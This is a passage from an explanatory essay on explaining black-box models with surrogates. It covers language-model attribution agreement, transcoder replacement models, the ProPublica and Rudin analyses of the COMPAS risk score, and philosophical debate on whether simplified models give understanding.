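- **Attributions:** how well the changes in log-odds track each other when the researchers delete one sentence at a time.
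- **Internal signals:** how similar the models' attention and internal responses to the same deletions are, which requires access to both models' insides.
- **Across levels:** how well the surrogate's internal signals predict the target's attributions.

The measure for BoolQ is r², the squared correlation. Unlike the R-squared used for surrogates so far, it does not count a difference in scale as an error.

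Two models can give similar answers while relying on different parts of the text. For the median pair of models, r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Deleting single words instead of sentences gave an r² of 0.168 for attributions. Random variation in the measurements cannot explain the sentence-level figure, because repeated measurements agreed with an r² of at least 0.913. Across all the tasks, models agreed more on predictions than on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

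The size of the difference depends heavily on how one pools the questions.

| BoolQ questions included | r² for predictions | r² for attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

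Much of the agreement on predictions comes from the difference between yes-questions and no-questions, just as the one-split bicycle surrogate's entire R-squared came from the difference between winter and summer. This difference doesn't raise agreement on attributions, because each attribution compares the same question with and without one sentence. Among questions with the same answer, predictions agree only slightly more than attributions, and among questions that both models get right, attributions agree more. Keeping only the questions both models get right also narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower r² for predictions. Agreement on predictions is therefore poor evidence of agreement on attributions, but the pooled figures exaggerate the gap between the two.

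Similarity between the models' internals was no better as evidence. The open models' average attention patterns agreed closely on BoolQ, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention accounted for less than 1% of the variance in another's attributions. Deleting a sentence changed the models' internal representations by similar amounts, but not in similar directions relative to the answer.

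A surrogate can still be useful for some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In one third of the questions, a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer. On these, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a simple count of shared words. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen was no more accurate on the questions where it was most confident.

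### Replacement models and tests by intervention

Some researchers with access to a language model's insides build a more readable substitute for part of it. A language model alternates attention layers with layers of artificial neurons, which are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to reproduce the output of the neuron layers (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). It has up to 30 million units, called features, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them inactive at any one time. Many features respond to something people can name, such as the word "digital" or a number that ends in 6. Replacing the neuron layers with the transcoder, while keeping the original attention layers, gives a replacement model.

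The best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50% of the test prompts. This figure is hard to compare with others because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a much smaller model, but on a narrow set of prompts. Easy words can raise agreement a great deal. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a base model with no adapter predicted the same next word as a version trained further in reasoning about 61% of the time. Adding adapters trained to imitate that version raised agreement to between 86% and 91%.

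A surrogate may match a model's internal values closely by copying details that don't affect the output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), researchers kept only the most active of a model's neurons and trained a simple linear correction for the rest. This substitute matched the original's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the neuron layers' internal values much less accurately. Some of what the transcoders had learned to reproduce therefore did not affect the output.

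To explain a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed and add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt. This correction guarantees that the replacement has 100% fidelity on the prompt, so the match is no evidence that it works like the original. The explanation is a graph of which features activate or suppress which others. To test it, the researchers change some features inside the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions.

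For example, researchers examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to their graph of the computation, one path works out the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

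The researchers also ran large numbers of these tests. The strength of influence between two features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. They then made the same change in the original and corrected replacement models and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The detailed case studies were less demanding tests because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the effect was largest.

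*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation drawn from a replacement model primarily explains the replacement. This objection applies only partly to the interventions, because the researchers measured their effects in the original model. A replacement that misrepresented the original's computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear.

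### Wrong steps behind the right answers

To find out whether a transcoder can match a network perfectly and still misdescribe it, researchers have built tiny networks whose every step they know. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses one with four inputs, a, b, c and d, that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

In one test network, the first layer computes XORs, each of which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the network solves the problem in one step, but the network cannot produce the answer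 when its second-layer neuron is disabled.

The penalty on active features encourages this shortcut. Once a feature is active in an early layer, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another feature there adds more. Real language models show signs of the same tendency. In a transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and in one for Gemma 2, nearly all the influence on the output came from features in the first two layers. Transcoders that worked on one layer at a time did not show this pattern. The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

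Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on preliminary results, found a different error. The original network returned the absolute value of each input number. When one data point with three non-zero numbers made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature just for that point, because training penalized using one feature less than using three. The original network treated that point like any other. Olah almost eliminated the error by also training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, which records how each output responds to a small change in each input. He does not claim this is the ideal remedy for real models.

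Another test replaces only some of a network's layers and keeps the rest of the original. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* used it to check the bridging loss, a part of the training objective. Without this loss, the adapters' internal values stayed close to the target's, but the output probabilities differed much more when researchers mixed the two models' layers. The low average error inside the network did not reflect differences that affected later layers.

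### Models that nobody can inspect

All of these interventions require access to the original model's inner workings. Someone who can only query the model can change a patient's record or delete a sentence and check whether the output changes as the surrogate predicts. This tests claims about which inputs matter, but it may not reveal the steps between input and output. The XOR network and its one-step copy give the same answer on all 16 possible inputs, so someone who could only submit those inputs could not tell which one was answering. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* therefore claimed too much when it cited 98.7% agreement to rule out the substitute's quality as the reason a circuit was missing from its graphs.

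The success rates don't apply to models whose inner workings are unknown, either. Astra found 96% of planted flaws in models with 25 features, when the flaws were large and of three announced kinds. A hospital that buys a commercial model doesn't know how many flaws the model has or what they look like, so it can't use the 96% figure to estimate how many an audit has missed. The hospital could plant its own flaws by altering the model's predictions before the auditor sees them, as Liu and Yang did, but this would measure only how well the auditor finds flaws like the ones the hospital thought of.

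Researchers can have full access to a model without fully knowing how it works. They can test any single step in an explanation of GPT-2, for example, by intervening on the model, but they have no complete account of how GPT-2 works to compare the whole explanation with.

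## How a regression was used to explain the COMPAS risk score

Courts and jails in the United States use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the commercial reoffending score that Tan and colleagues studied with Distill-and-Compare. Northpointe, now called equivant, makes it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple regression to COMPAS scores and concluded that black defendants got higher scores than comparable white defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that the regression handled age badly and that the apparent effect of race may be a by-product of this. Neither group could check its approximation against the actual formula, because neither had access to it.

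The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, which come from the defendant's answers or from criminal records. Race is not one of them, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Most of the items concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score, according to Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances*. The software groups the relevant items into subscales, combines these with the defendant's age into a raw score, and converts that to a scale from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. COMPAS produces one score for crime in general and another for violent crime.

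Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an outline of the violent score:

$$-w_1\,\text{age} - w_2\,\text{age at first arrest} + w_3\,\text{violence} + w_4\,\text{vocation/education} + w_5\,\text{noncompliance}.$$

The last three terms are subscales. The guide omits the weights and does not explain how the items make up each subscale. *Layered Opacity* (2022) quotes the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which said in a 2016 sentencing case that Northpointe considers COMPAS "a proprietary instrument and a trade secret". Outsiders also could not run the software on invented defendants. They had only the scores it had already given to real people and some of the inputs.

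### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full specification. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept those assessed before trial and matched them to the county's criminal records. The main regression is a logistic regression covering 6,172 defendants, and it predicts the log-odds that a defendant's general score is medium or high rather than low.

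| Variable | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 |
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | 1.308 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 |
| Misdemeanour charge (compared with felony) | −0.311 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 |
| Female | 0.221 |
| Constant | −1.526 |

The regression also had coefficients for four smaller racial groups. It has the form of a global surrogate, because its target is the score, but two of its variables cannot be inputs to COMPAS. The questionnaire has no question about race, and nobody knew at the time of scoring who would reoffend. ProPublica included these variables to compare black and white defendants who were otherwise alike, including in whether they later reoffended. Its table of results contains no agreement rate or other measure of fidelity.

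ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This figure follows from the table. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, every term except the constant is zero, and the predicted probability is 17.9%. For a black man who is otherwise the same, it is 25.9%, which is 45% more. The percentage differs for other defendants. With five prior offences, for example, the two probabilities are 45% and 57%, so the black man is only 26% more likely to get a higher score. A similar regression for the violent score, on 4,020 defendants, gave a figure of 77%, again for a defendant with no prior offences.

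In its news story, ProPublica said it had run "a statistical test that isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender. The regression supports a narrower claim, that black defendants more often had a medium or high score than other defendants in the same age band who matched on the other variables. Because the regression grouped age into three bands, whether it isolated race from age depends on how well those bands represent age.

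ProPublica's published regression treats everyone within an age band as the same age, and the rerun in Berkeley D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)* also uses age categories. Critics have sometimes wrongly described the regression as linear in age. In the abstract of an early version of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin and colleagues wrote that ProPublica had "assumed linearity in age". The 2020 version describes the bands correctly. Some code posted in March 2018 by the GitHub user thejefflarson (2018), apparently ProPublica's Jeff Larson, does enter age in years, but it is two years newer than the published analysis.

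### The lowest score at each age

Rudin and colleagues wanted to recover the contribution of age even though they lacked many of the other inputs. They had most of the criminal history items, but none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They object that ProPublica's regression and Distill-and-Compare could both have attributed the effects of these missing inputs to the features that were present.

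They solved this by looking only at the lowest score at each age. Suppose age by itself lowers the score by 1 point between 20 and 40, and the unseen answers add an average of 0.8 points at age 20 and 0.3 at age 40. The average score will fall by 1.5 points between those ages, and a regression on age alone will attribute the whole 1.5 to age. But if at least one person of each age gave only the least risky answers, the lowest score at 20 and the lowest at 40 will differ by exactly 1 point.

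This works under four assumptions:

1. The raw score is a sum of separate contributions from age, age at first arrest and the subscales.
2. The subscales can raise the score but never lower it.
3. The lowest possible score at a given age belongs to someone whose first arrest was at that age and who has zero on every subscale.
4. For most ages, the data include at least one such person.

In the Broward County data, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age bends, whereas it would be straight if the guide's formula were literally true. Rudin and colleagues first fitted a smooth curve to this edge and discarded fewer than ten people for each score who fell clearly below it, reasoning that their recorded ages were probably wrong. They then fitted connected straight segments to the lowest scores among people whose first arrest was at their current age and who had no known criminal history.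 This left 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violent one.

| Score | Age range | Change in raw score per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| General | Over 50 | −0.021 |
| Violent | Up to 22 | −0.205 |
| Violent | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| Violent | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Violent | Over 48 | −0.026 |

If this curve is right, the general raw score falls by nearly 0.9 points between ages 25 and 45, but ProPublica's regression puts everyone in that range in its middle age band. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in that band, although on the curve a 27-year-old scores 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old with the same record. The regression can't attribute any of this difference to age, so it will attribute some of it to race, which is correlated with age. This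 is the same kind of error as using temperature to explain a model that relies on the season.

It is unclear how much of the race coefficient arises in this way. The medians cover defendants of all ages, so the average age difference within the band may be less than six years, and raw points can't be compared directly with log-odds. Rerunning the regression with the bent curve in place of the bands would test this directly, by showing how far the coefficient shrinks. When Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly different data, the coefficient for race was again large, but they relied on a different test for their own argument.

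### The test for race

They subtracted the age curve from each person's raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race as a feature. If the remainder depended strongly on race or on something closely related to it, adding race should have noticeably improved the predictions. The table gives the typical error (RMSE) in raw-score points.

| Type of model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violent score, without race | Violent score, with race |
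|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

The improvements are small, and Rudin and colleagues hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for. They also cite Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well and found which depend most and least on race. When surrogates that fit almost equally well differ in how much they depend on race, we can't use their fit to choose between them.

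Including race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, and even a small reduction can reflect a difference that matters to the people concerned. Suppose half the defendants are black, as in ProPublica's sample, and race is unrelated to the other features. If the remainders of black and other defendants with the same criminal history differ by δ on average, including race lowers the mean squared error by δ²/4. For the boosted trees and the general score, the mean squared error fell from 0.271 to 0.256, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.25 points. That is more than the effect of four years of age on the score of a defendant under 33. The calculation doesn't give the direction of the difference, and some of the improvement may be due to chance. But race is correlated with criminal history in these data, so the same improvement would require a larger difference.

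Rudin and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to check that their curve had removed the influence of age. Adding age to the models for the general remainder reduced the error by 0.003 to 0.006, which they took as a sign that little dependence on age was left. Adding race reduced it by 0.009 to 0.015.

A more serious problem is that Rudin and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between the remainders and criminal history, which enters both scores according to Northpointe's guide. They list possible reasons, including flaws in their data, wrongly reconstructed items and errors in the scores themselves. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges had a violent score of 1, the lowest possible, and they suspect that COMPAS had received incorrect or incomplete information about such people. Whatever the reason, a method that can barely detect a dependence on criminal history could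 also miss a dependence on race, or on answers about work that are related to race.

The age curve is also uncertain because Rudin and colleagues could check the fourth assumption only for the subscales they had. If hardly any 19-year-old defendants have both finished school and found steady work, even the lowest scores at that age would include some points for education and employment, and the curve would be too steep among the young. This error is most likely below the age of 22, where the violent score's curve is steepest. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses about COMPAS, because only its designers know the truth.

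### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in the journal that published the paper. They said that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken "a clearly informal description" in the guide for a complete technical one, and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the description is an equation, and that a practitioner or reporter could easily take it literally too. They read the reply as a sign that the company transforms age before weighting it. That would fit a bent curve, although the passage they quote doesn't confirm that the company uses any particular transformation.

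Another objection, from Jackson and Mendoza, was that Rudin and colleagues compared models with and without age but kept age at first arrest, which is correlated with age, in both. A model without age can partly reconstruct it from that feature, so the comparison is weaker evidence about whether any dependence on age remains. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and couldn't extract one. This isn't very reassuring, because the guide lists age at first arrest as an input.

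In its most useful correction, Northpointe said that COMPAS counts a person's arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, the lower edge of the plot of the general remainder against criminal history became somewhat clearer, and they now thought cleaner data might reveal how the score uses criminal history. Using the wrong input therefore seems to explain at least part of their earlier failure to find a strong relationship. It may also have affected the results of the test for race, which controlled for the same criminal-history data.

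Jackson and Mendoza also argued that the model is not really secret, because every agency that uses it has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues replied that defendants do not have this access. In Wisconsin, sentencing reports that include a COMPAS score must warn the court that Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs the factors. Rudin and colleagues did welcome Northpointe's effort to make the model public under a patent.

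### Unequal error rates

ProPublica's best-known finding comes from comparing scores with outcomes, not from the regression. The reporters did this for 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up, again counting medium and high scores together.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Had a low score, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
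| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

Calculating these percentages requires only each person's score, race and later record, not a surrogate. The percentages wouldn't change if Northpointe published its formula, so a mistake about the shape of the age effect can't undermine them.

Mistakes in the records could have affected the regression. ProPublica matched people by name and date of birth, and estimated from a sample of 400 that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also identifies a data-processing mistake in the datasets that ProPublica released. Northpointe objected to counting medium scores as higher risk, which it said inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the racial disparity became starker when it adjusted the cut-off as the company had suggested.

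In Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica*, the company rejected the conclusion of racial bias altogether. The title of its full reply refers to "predictive parity", which means that people given the same rating reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race. The last row of the table shows that this was roughly true. Write r for the share of a group that reoffends, PPV for the share of its higher-risk members who do, FPR for the first row of the table and FNR for the second. Then

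$$\text{FPR} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}).$$

In ProPublica's data, the recorded rate of reoffending, r, is 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if PPV and FNR had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been about 60% higher for black defendants. Unless the score predicts perfectly, PPV, FNR and the false positive rate can't all be equal across groups whose recorded rates of reoffending differ.

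Rudin and colleagues consider a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants because they are younger on average. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica must have considered age and criminal history acceptable grounds for a higher score, since it controlled for both in its regression, and that raw error rates control for neither. In their abstract, they call the age rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. But the COMPAS gap is about 21 points, and they concede in the body of the paper that COMPAS seems to be more unequal than the age rule. They add that a simple rule based on age and prior offences does match the COMPAS gap.

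None of this removes the gap in error rates, and even a perfect surrogate could not settle the disagreement over whether that gap is unfair. The age rule ignores race and still has unequal error rates, while a score that used race openly, with a different cut-off for each group, could have equal false positive rates. Evidence about what the score depends on therefore has to be judged separately from evidence about whom it gets wrong.

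Rudin and colleagues have shown that ProPublica's regression could not support the claim to have isolated the effect of race, but they have not shown that the claim was false. The mistake still mattered, because the story reached a wide audience and, by their account, led to much of the research on algorithmic fairness. They could find the problem only because ProPublica had released its data and code. COMPAS is a single, unusually controversial score, so we cannot infer from it how often surrogates lead to such mistakes. Estimating that would require collecting many published surrogates of models whose formulas later became known and counting how many had misled their readers.

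## Whether a simplified model can give understanding of the original

The dispute over ProPublica's regression is part of a wider disagreement about explaining black boxes with simpler models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and others whose decisions can do serious harm should use models that people can read instead of black boxes. Several philosophers have replied that scientists learn a great deal from simplified models that are partly false, and that people might learn from surrogates in the same way.

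### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does, so a global surrogate is a clear example. She argues that explanations "must be wrong", because if one matched the black box everywhere, people could use it instead. A single decision tree that exactly copies a forest fits her conclusion, since it could replace the forest if it is small and explains little if it is very large.

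An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such an explanation, and therefore can't trust the black box either. This conclusion seems too strong, because anyone who has both models can check whether they agree on a given case. People might also have other reasons to trust a black box, such as a long record of correct predictions. The argument is stronger for a defendant or loan applicant who sees only the surrogate and can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

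A surrogate and the original model may agree on a case for different reasons. Rudin points out that even a near-perfect copy may use completely different features from the original. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate could match such a model fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest for black defendants, and a judge who read the rule would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, and she would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

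She also lists practical problems. When a black box goes wrong, its owner has to troubleshoot two models instead of one. A judge who knows that a crime was unusually cruel can't tell how far to adjust a black box's risk score, or whether the score already reflects the cruelty.

Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger one would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task.

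### Whether an equally accurate readable model exists

Rudin's argument against surrogates depends most on the premise that people can usually find a readable model of similar accuracy. If they can, they have little reason to accept a surrogate's faults. But a hospital that can't find such a model has to choose between a less accurate readable model, an unexplained black box and a black box with an imperfect explanation. Rudin's objections don't show that the third option is the worst.

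Much of Rudin's evidence comes from her own work. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team more, because it led them to errors in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead entered a readable additive model, which won a prize. She reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

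Andrés Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* offers further support. It describes a checklist that Jung and colleagues (2017) made for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only age and previous failures to appear in court, but on a dataset of 165,000 cases it did as well as random forests with 64 features. The same method was competitive in 22 other areas of decision-making. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, additive models did slightly worse than black boxes. Whether that counts as equal performance depends on how serious a wrong prediction would be.

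All of this concerns data in tables, with features that mean something to people. Fleisher (2022) notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that many developers see a significant advantage in neural networks for images, translation and games. Rudin's counterexample is an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It is about as accurate as the network it is based on. However, it learns what counts as similar, so a person can see which heads it matched but not why it rated them as similar.

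Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that some simple model is nearly as accurate as the best one. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Finite data often can't distinguish between many different models, so this set may be large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. This isn't guaranteed, since a large set could contain only complicated models. Rudin acknowledges that even if a simple model exists, finding it may take heavy computation and expertise that many organisations lack.

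The premise is therefore strongest for tabular data with meaningful features. This is also where people can use readable surrogates, since a decision tree doesn't help if nobody knows what its features mean. This supports Rudin's argument when the person who wants an explanation also chooses the model. A journalist or defendant who wants to know how a court's existing score behaves can't choose the model, and may have to rely on a surrogate.

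### Learning from toy models

Páez defends simple surrogates by comparing them with toy models in science, such as the ideal gas model. That model falsely assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide, but it helps people see why a gas's pressure rises when its volume shrinks. Philosophers disagree about whether this is real understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks that idealised models provide understanding only in an honorific sense. Páez sides with Catherine Elgin, who asks only that a model be "true enough" for its context.

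He also discusses an important disanalogy, which is that a surrogate describes another model instead of the world. He thinks this is why surrogates don't fit either of two standard accounts of idealisation:

- Scientists make Galilean idealisations to get round calculations that are too hard for now, and hope to put the missing detail back later. Putting all the detail back into a surrogate would turn it into the black box that it was meant to explain.
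- Aristotelian idealisations keep only the factors that really make a difference. But several surrogates may match a black box equally well while using different features, so a good match does not identify those factors.

Páez attributes the second problem to the lack of any ground truth for surrogates to match. This claim is too strong, because the black box is itself a ground truth. It either uses temperature or it doesn't, even if we can't determine which by measuring the surrogate's fidelity.

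He proposes instead that a surrogate be treated as a tool. On this view, people understand a black box to the extent that they can use it and correctly predict what it would do with different inputs. He requires that a surrogate approximate the black box's performance to a reasonable degree, and that user studies show its intended readers can interpret it. What counts as reasonable depends on the reader, since a developer, a doctor and a patient want to do different things with the model.

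Páez's main example is a tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest that classified patients as at high or low risk of type II diabetes. Páez thinks patients would benefit most from the tree, because they could see that lowering their cholesterol and smoking less would affect their classification. His two conditions do not guarantee that these changes would affect the forest's classification. Suppose the tree uses smoking, but the forest ignores it and uses something correlated with it. A patient who gives up smoking will then move to a different leaf of the tree, but the forest's prediction will stay the same. Páez accepts that a surrogate may use different features from its target and that it doesn't supply causal knowledge. But by his own standard, a surrogate must answer what-if questions correctly, and a close match on recorded cases doesn't ensure that it will.

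His other two main examples are the bail checklist and a list of rules for predicting strokes. Both were learned from recorded data rather than from a black box's predictions, so they support Rudin's premise more than the case for surrogates.

### Separating idealisation from deception

Fleisher rejects what he calls the rationalization objection, which holds that an explanation model probably doesn't provide much understanding because it works differently from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs. He accepts that explanation models differ from the black box in these ways, but argues that successful scientific models differ from what they represent in the same ways. For example, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. The model is wildly unrealistic, but it shows how sharing can benefit each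 bat in the long run.

He describes three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation. It may make the model simple enough to grasp, show that a factor is unimportant by setting it to zero, or remove real influences so that one pattern stands out. His examples come from LIME, a local method, so applying the signs to global surrogates requires a further inference. He concedes that a plainly false model can be simple, and he treats the signs as evidence only when a model already succeeds by other standards, such as accurate predictions.

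Flagging is the hardest of these to carry over to a surrogate tree. It works in physics because competent users know that molecules interact, so they recognise that setting the interaction to zero is deliberate. A person who reads a small tree can't tell whether a feature is missing because the black box ignores it or because the tree was too small to include it.

Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle, and he accepts that successful uses may be rare now. He also agrees with Rudin that people have strong reason to prefer a readable model when it is about as accurate, so their practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

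Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to tell good idealisations from deceptive ones. One of her examples is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Her test asks what an explanation is for, whether its kind of simplification suits that purpose, whether it passes a suitable rule, and whether its readers understand its limits. She considers three possible rules:

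- The map rule requires g(x) = f(x) for every case x.
- The elimination rule requires that f's decision stay the same when one removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- The probability rule requires only that one of the other rules hold with a probability above some threshold.

Ordinary fidelity corresponds to the map rule with a probability attached. The elimination rule can catch errors that fidelity misses. If f relies on the season and the surrogate uses temperature instead, removing the season will change f's predictions. Sullivan knew of no experimental test of elimination, although Dai and colleagues came close when they added noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five. Testing elimination is difficult partly because f usually requires a value for every feature, so the tester has to replace the removed value and may create an unrealistic case.

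Sullivan applied her test to LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations (which describe a change that would reverse a decision) and found a considerable risk of failure. One remedy she considers is to use several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of bonding, but she warns that this may confuse people who are not engineers.

### A tree that leaves out a group

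These positions differ in the case of the bank whose surrogate agrees with its model on 97% of salaried applicants but only 60% of self-employed ones. Suppose the surrogate is a decision tree with three leaves. It rejects applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income and approves the others only if they earn at least €25,000. Debt really is the model's main feature for salaried applicants, but for self-employed applicants the model relies on how many years of accounts they can show, which does not appear in the tree.

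Under Rudin's argument, the bank could say that its model usually rejects people with high debts, as a summary of the model's predictions, but it could not tell an individual applicant that debt was the reason. The bank should also find out whether a readable model, perhaps with an extra rule for the self-employed, predicts repayment equally well.

According to Páez, whether a simplified model can give understanding of the original depends on who is reading it. The tree may be good enough for a new employee who wants a general idea of the model. But if a self-employed applicant pays off her debts because of the tree, the model may reject her again, in which case the tree has not helped her understand the model.

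Fleisher's view allows for more understanding than Rudin's in the case of salaried applicants. They could understand to a significant degree why the model rejected them, and leaving out the years of accounts would be a harmless idealisation. For self-employed applicants, the same omission hides the feature that decided their case.

Sullivan's rules give similar results. The tree fails the map rule because it disagrees with the model on 67 of the 1,000 applicants. With a threshold of 90%, it passes the probabilistic version for applicants as a whole but fails for the self-employed. Removing the years of accounts would leave most decisions about salaried applicants unchanged, but not those about self-employed ones. The tree could be an acceptable idealisation if it were clearly labelled as applying only to salaried applicants, but without that label it would mislead self-employed applicants.

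According to all four accounts, the bank should not use this tree to explain a decision to a self-employed applicant. But reading the tree would not reveal the problem, because nothing in it shows that the self-employed are different.

### What readers notice

For both Páez and Sullivan, whether a simplified model gives understanding depends partly on the reader, so their accounts need evidence from user studies. Such studies are not routine. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of the 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included a user study.

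Bastani and colleagues tested a global surrogate, the diabetes tree. As Páez describes the study, participants used either the tree or a list of rules to work out what-if cases and identify high-risk groups. They answered more questions about risky groups correctly with the tree. This shows that a surrogate's form affects how well people can read it, but not whether they would notice where the tree's predictions differ from the forest's. To test that, researchers could ask people who have read the bank's tree to predict the model's decisions for both kinds of applicant and say how confident they are. Overconfidence about the self-employed would show that readers had missed the tree's limits.

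Other studies bear on surrogates only indirectly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. They showed people models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of features and in whether their workings were visible. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

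These participants saw the model itself, so poor fidelity can't explain the result. The result is also a problem for Rudin, who expects readable models to make flaws easier to find. Her argument may still hold for developers who spend weeks with a model, since their task differs from the one in these experiments.

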